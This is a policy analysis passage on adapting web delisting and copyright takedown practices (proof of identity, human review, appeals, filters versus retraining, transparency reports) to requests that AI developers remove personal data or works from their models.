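Requesters also have to say what they want removed. One person in the Swedish case had left some web addresses out of Google's form. The court held that Google could not ignore the other information he had given, because the GDPR prescribes no format for a request and a company can't use its form to restrict the right. Meta's demand for evidence from its AI's answers is hard to reconcile with that ruling. The CNIL allows developers to ask requesters for revealing prompts but recommends that developers also test the model themselves with a prepared list of prompts. A developer can run 150 prompts automatically, while most people would give up after a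 few.

The choice of form can also decide which rules apply. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD (2022), found that Google led people through a series of pages where they could unknowingly pick an option that took their request outside data protection law. Only one of the forms mentioned that law. A developer with separate forms for privacy, copyright and safety should move a misfiled request to the right team instead of rejecting it.

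Published criteria carry over to models almost unchanged, although copyright takedown and privacy delisting use very different ones. Google delists a link after a copyright notice if the notice is complete and Google finds no other problem. For a privacy request, it weighs the person's interests against the public's, and a model developer should do the same.

In one CNIL example, a developer may in principle refuse to erase a public figure from a model that correctly describes their role, because retraining is expensive. In another, a model for insurers reveals how much a claimant received in a settlement, and the developer should find a solution. Both results seem right, but cost is a poor reason for the first, because a filter would be cheap and retraining may become cheaper. The better reason is that people need to know who holds public office.

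### Human judgement and automatic matching

Software can check whether a form is complete, but that check is not enough to reveal what a requester has left out. *Three years of the Right To Be Forgotten*, a 2018 summary of Google's data, describes a requester with two convictions for domestic violence in the previous five years. The person told Google that the first was "spent", meaning that local law no longer required them to disclose it, and said that all the pages in the request were about that conviction. Reviewers discovered the second conviction, which was not spent.

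A developer should keep human review for requests about crime, professional conduct and politics. Google told European regulators that it had trained a large team of reviewers to work in the EU's languages and could refer requests to senior people. An AI system could do much of the background research, but a person should make the decision and explain it. Requests about phone numbers and home addresses need less care, since Google granted nearly all of them and a developer can quickly undo a mistake in a filter. Automatic matching also suits song lyrics, as long as someone can correct it when it blocks a quotation.

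The DSA's temporary suspensions are a better way to deter false requests than the American penalty, which victims can rarely collect. A developer could also limit how many requests a new account can make.

Neither measure would help with honest requests that damage a model. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, studied what happens when people choose their requests strategically. They measured the damage as

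error after the deletions − error before them.

They then selected examples with a high Shapley value, an estimate of an example's average contribution to the model across many possible combinations of training data. In tests on image classifiers, deleting these examples did clearly more damage than deleting the same number at random.

Coordinated deletion requests could all be valid. In one scenario, a guild of romance novelists votes to have all its members ask a company to delete their books. This is closer to a strike than to fraud, and a developer has no good reason to punish it. Researchers often test unlearning on randomly chosen examples, so their results may understate the damage from coordinated requests. The effect on a large language model would probably be smaller, since one guild's novels are a tiny part of its training data, but developers should still test the model after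 each batch of deletions.

### Notice when there is no publisher

Google used to defend its notices to publishers as a way to catch mistakes, telling regulators in 2014 that information from site owners had led it to reconsider removals and restore results, according to Fortune (2014). The Stockholm court found this argument difficult to understand, because Google sent the notices only after it had removed the link. The court's reasoning is weak, since a notice sent after removal can still lead to a correction, as when the *Guardian* got several links restored. But Google lost, and Sweden's highest administrative court declined to hear its appeal in December 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert.

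A developer usually has no publisher to notify, but it can tell two other groups.

The first is the chatbot's users. Google displayed a notice on its results pages that some results "may have been removed under data protection law in Europe". A chatbot could show a similar notice whenever someone asks about a private individual, whether or not that person has made a request. If the notice appeared only for people who had made requests, it would reveal who they were. The CNIL warns of a similar risk with filters that use a list of names, because the gaps in a model's answers can help someone work out who objected.

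The second group is the companies that build products on the model. The GDPR generally requires an organisation that erases personal data to tell anyone it shared the data with. The CNIL suggests contracts that require customers to use a regularly updated version of the model. This should work for business customers, but a developer can't send a notice to someone who downloaded the weights anonymously.

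### Appeals, including from people who never asked for anything

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which assesses how open AI developers are, recommends that they adopt social media's established processes for explaining restrictions and handling appeals. The Digital Services Act's version is the best one to copy because it serves both the people who request removals and the users affected by them. If a developer refuses a removal request, the requester should get specific reasons and a second reviewer. A user who sees that the chatbot has withheld something should be able to ask for a review of that decision, without learning who requested the removal.

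Removing some people's data from a model can also expose someone else's, a problem that operators of the older systems didn't have to consider. Cianfarani and Cohen imagine Bob, who tests an open-weight model before its release, finds nothing about himself and makes no removal request. The developer then processes everyone else's requests in one batch and publishes the weights. The new model reproduces Bob's personal information, and he can no longer do anything about it. Alice uses a hosted model that the developer keeps updating, so when the same thing happens to her, she can still make a request.

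Borkar and colleagues' experiment with email addresses suggests that Bob's problem is plausible. A developer could reduce the risk by letting people test the model again after the removals and before release. A second round of removals might expose someone else, so the developer would have to stop at some point, but one extra round would be better than none.

Reinstatement and country limits work far better with filters than with changes to the weights. Country limits matter more now that laws outside Europe also cover models. A 2024 California law, AB 1008, extends deletion rights for personal data to AI systems that can output it, as Higa, Bedikian and Costa (2025) explain in *The Right to Be Forgotten Is Dead*.

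### Records of people who want to be forgotten

A public archive of forget requests would be a bad idea for requests about people, even though Lumen's archive made it possible for researchers to find mistakes in copyright notices. In 2022 the AEPD fined Google €10 million for two infringements, one of which was sending people's removal requests to Lumen. The data sent included their identities, email addresses and reasons, along with the web addresses they wanted removed. People could not object to this, and Google's privacy policy did not mention it. The AEPD concluded that publishing the requests frustrated the purpose of erasure. Lumen later deleted the data at the AEPD's request, according to CPO Magazine.

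An archive can still include requests about songs and books, since their titles are rarely secret. For requests about people, a developer could let outside auditors examine a random sample of decisions in confidence and publish the share they disagreed with. The sample has to be random because if people could opt out, those with the most embarrassing requests probably would, and those requests are often the hardest to decide.

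The developer has to keep a list of names for itself, even if it retrains. Otherwise its crawler will collect the same pages again for the next model. Hashing the names gives only limited protection, since someone who stole the list could hash every name in a phone book and look for matches. The list needs strict access controls and should hold as little as possible about why each person is on it.

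### The verdicts

| Practice | Verdict | What it would mean for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Name-only scope | Carries over with changes | Filter answers that connect the person with the fact; retraining can't be this narrow |
| Proof of identity | Carries over with changes | Ask for more proof when a false request would do more harm |
| Proof of ownership | Carries over with changes | Vet owners and record when copyright expires |
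| Published criteria | Carries over | Weigh privacy against the public interest, as for delisting |
| Burden of proof | Carries over with changes | The person must show that a published claim is false; the developer suppresses claims that have no source |
| Human review | Carries over for disputed facts about people | Use automatic matching for phone numbers, addresses and exact text |
| American damages for false notices | Does not carry over | Suspend repeat offenders, as under the DSA |
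| Notice to publishers | Does not carry over | Show users a general notice and inform companies that use the model |
| Appeal | Carries over with changes | Open it to refused requesters and to users whose answers the filter blocks |
| Reinstatement | Carries over for filters only | Keep filter entries separate so that staff can reverse each one |
| Country limits | Carries over for filters only | Changes to a shared model apply everywhere |
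| Transparency reports | Carries over | Publish requests, outcomes and errors for each kind of request |
| Public research archive | Carries over for works only | Use confidential audits for requests about people |

### A developer with 100,000 requests a year

Suppose a developer receives 100,000 requests a year from people who want its chatbot to stop giving out a fact about them. If it grants them at Google's rate of 51.3%, it approves 51,300. This is only a rough guide, because Google's rate is for web addresses, and each request to Google contains about four. The developer can add each approved request to a filter within days, or delete the material from its training data before it trains its next annual model.

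Either way, it has to review the requests. Google's totals show that it received about 155,000 in 2016, when fewer than 50 employees reviewed them, according to Deccan Herald. If each worked 1,700 hours a year, they spent at most 33 minutes per request:

50 × 1,700 hours / 155,000 requests ≈ 0.55 hours.

At that pace, 100,000 requests would take about 55,000 hours, or a year's work for 32 full-time reviewers. Even if testing the model doubled the time, a large developer could easily afford the staff.

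The number of namesakes affected depends on the type of filter. If each requester shares a full name with 20 other people, a filter that blocks whole names would affect about a million people who had asked for nothing. A filter that blocks only the particular fact, but confuses the requester with one namesake in a hundred, would affect about 10,000. The figure of 20 is invented, but even with two namesakes per requester, blocking whole names would affect twice as many bystanders as requesters.

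Assume also that 2% of the approvals, about 1,026, are wrong, for example because someone forged a document. Suppose the developer discovers half of these, 513, three months after approving them and never discovers the rest.

With filters, each of the 513 mistakes lasts three months. With removal at the next training run, the developer discovers three-quarters of the mistakes before training starts, so they do no harm. The other 128 each last a year, until the next model. Either way, information is wrongly withheld for a total of about 1,540 months (513 × 3 or 128 × 12).

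But people with valid requests do much worse under the second option. Their requests arrive throughout the year, so they wait six months on average. For about 50,000 people, that adds up to 25,000 years of exposure. The option also misses the GDPR's deadline. The CNIL allows developers to save up requests for periodic retraining but suggests using filters in the meantime.

The developer can combine the two by filtering at once and deleting from the training data only what it approved at least three months earlier:

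| | Filter only | Removal at the next run only | Filter first, removal after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait | Days | Six months | Days |
| Namesakes affected by a fact filter | About 10,000 | None | About 10,000 |
| Discovered mistakes that last until another training run | 0 | About 128 | 0 |
| Information still in the weights | Yes | Only until the next run, if the developer finds every copy | Until the next run, or the one after for recent requests |

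The third option looks best under these assumptions. Real mistakes won't all surface within three months, so a few would still reach the training data. The developer should also keep the filter after retraining, because the chatbot might find the same fact on the web.

### Proposals for governing forget requests

Some researchers want to extend the American liability shield, section 512, to AI developers. Henderson and colleagues explain in *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023) why it may not already protect those developers. To qualify, a host must store material at the direction of a user, but a chatbot generates its own answers. In a case against Amazon, a court was unconvinced that the shield covered copyrighted material that the company's algorithms had selected. That ruling doesn't bind other courts, and a website that hosts models its users upload might have a better case.

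Henderson and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could clarify that the copyright safe harbor covers model developers, or create a new one for developers with sufficiently strong safeguards. Developers would then probably respond to a takedown request by adding the work to an output filter. A safe harbor would give small developers some certainty, since fair use is hard to predict and no safeguard is perfect.

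The main danger is over-removal, as under section 512. A developer that wanted to keep its legal shield would have even less reason than a host to refuse a bad notice, because there would be no uploader to object. Henderson and colleagues themselves warn against filtering out facts, parodies and short quotations used for commentary. Lawmakers could therefore make the shield depend on tests of how often the filter misses protected text and how often it blocks lawful text, so that a developer that blocked everything would also lose its protection.

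*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers publish regular reports modelled on those of social media companies. It takes three principles from the better platform reports: put the information in one place, structure it clearly and explain the context. It adds three that platforms mostly neglected: let someone independent choose what to report, use the same measures for every company, and publish the methods behind the numbers. If a developer won't disclose a figure, it should leave the entry in the report and explain why.

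Platforms estimate how much rule-breaking they miss by checking a random sample of posts, and AI developers could also borrow this method. For forget requests, a developer could sample blocked answers to see how many it should have allowed, and question the model about a sample of approved requests to see how often it still gives the facts. The developer would learn much more from these two numbers than from the number of requests granted.

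But outsiders usually can't verify such reports, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge. Companies can also stop publishing them. Eighty-eight technology companies had published transparency reports by 2021, but new voluntary reporting from the major platforms then fell steeply. A legal duty to publish would address that decline but not the verification problem, since the DSA's compulsory reports often contradicted the platforms' own database entries. The confidential audits would have to cover the published figures too.

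The CNIL prefers general rules to blacklists. Under such rules, software would detect personal data in an answer and replace it with a pseudonym, so nobody would have to make a request. This would work well for the insurers' model, which doesn't need to name claimants. It would work badly for a general chatbot, because a history of the French Revolution with the names replaced would be useless. The CNIL limits these rules to products that aren't meant to output personal data and accepts a secure blacklist for others. Chatbot operators would probably handle most removal requests with such a blacklist.

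Others want to change how developers build models. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the right to erasure can apply to data inside a model, but that developers can't add current unlearning methods to existing systems and would have to redesign the whole model-building process, with unclear consequences. FlexOlmo shows that such a redesign can work for a newspaper's archive, with some loss of quality, but nobody has shown that it can work for millions of individuals.

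Staufer proposes the WikiMem test for handling forget requests, and regulators could run it too. But to run it, the developer would have to compile a profile of someone who wants the developer to know less about them, including guesses about their health or criminal record. The developer should run the test only if the person agrees, and delete the results after confirming that the suppression works.

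Higa and colleagues doubt that takedown processes can cope with AI at all, and suggest alternatives. One is federated learning, which trains a model on people's own devices so that the company never collects their data. It would do little for Susan, because her number is on a public web page. Another is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit what the model can learn from any single example. The noise makes models less accurate, and Henderson and colleagues point out that the method can fail when the same text appears many times. A model could still memorise song lyrics that fans had copied onto a hundred sites, because each copy would count as a separate example.

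Their doubts about scale seem too strong for removal requests, if about 30 reviewers can handle 100,000 a year. Their doubts are better justified for answers that a chatbot has already given, because users may have saved or shared them, and a developer can't realistically trace every copy and persuade people to delete it.
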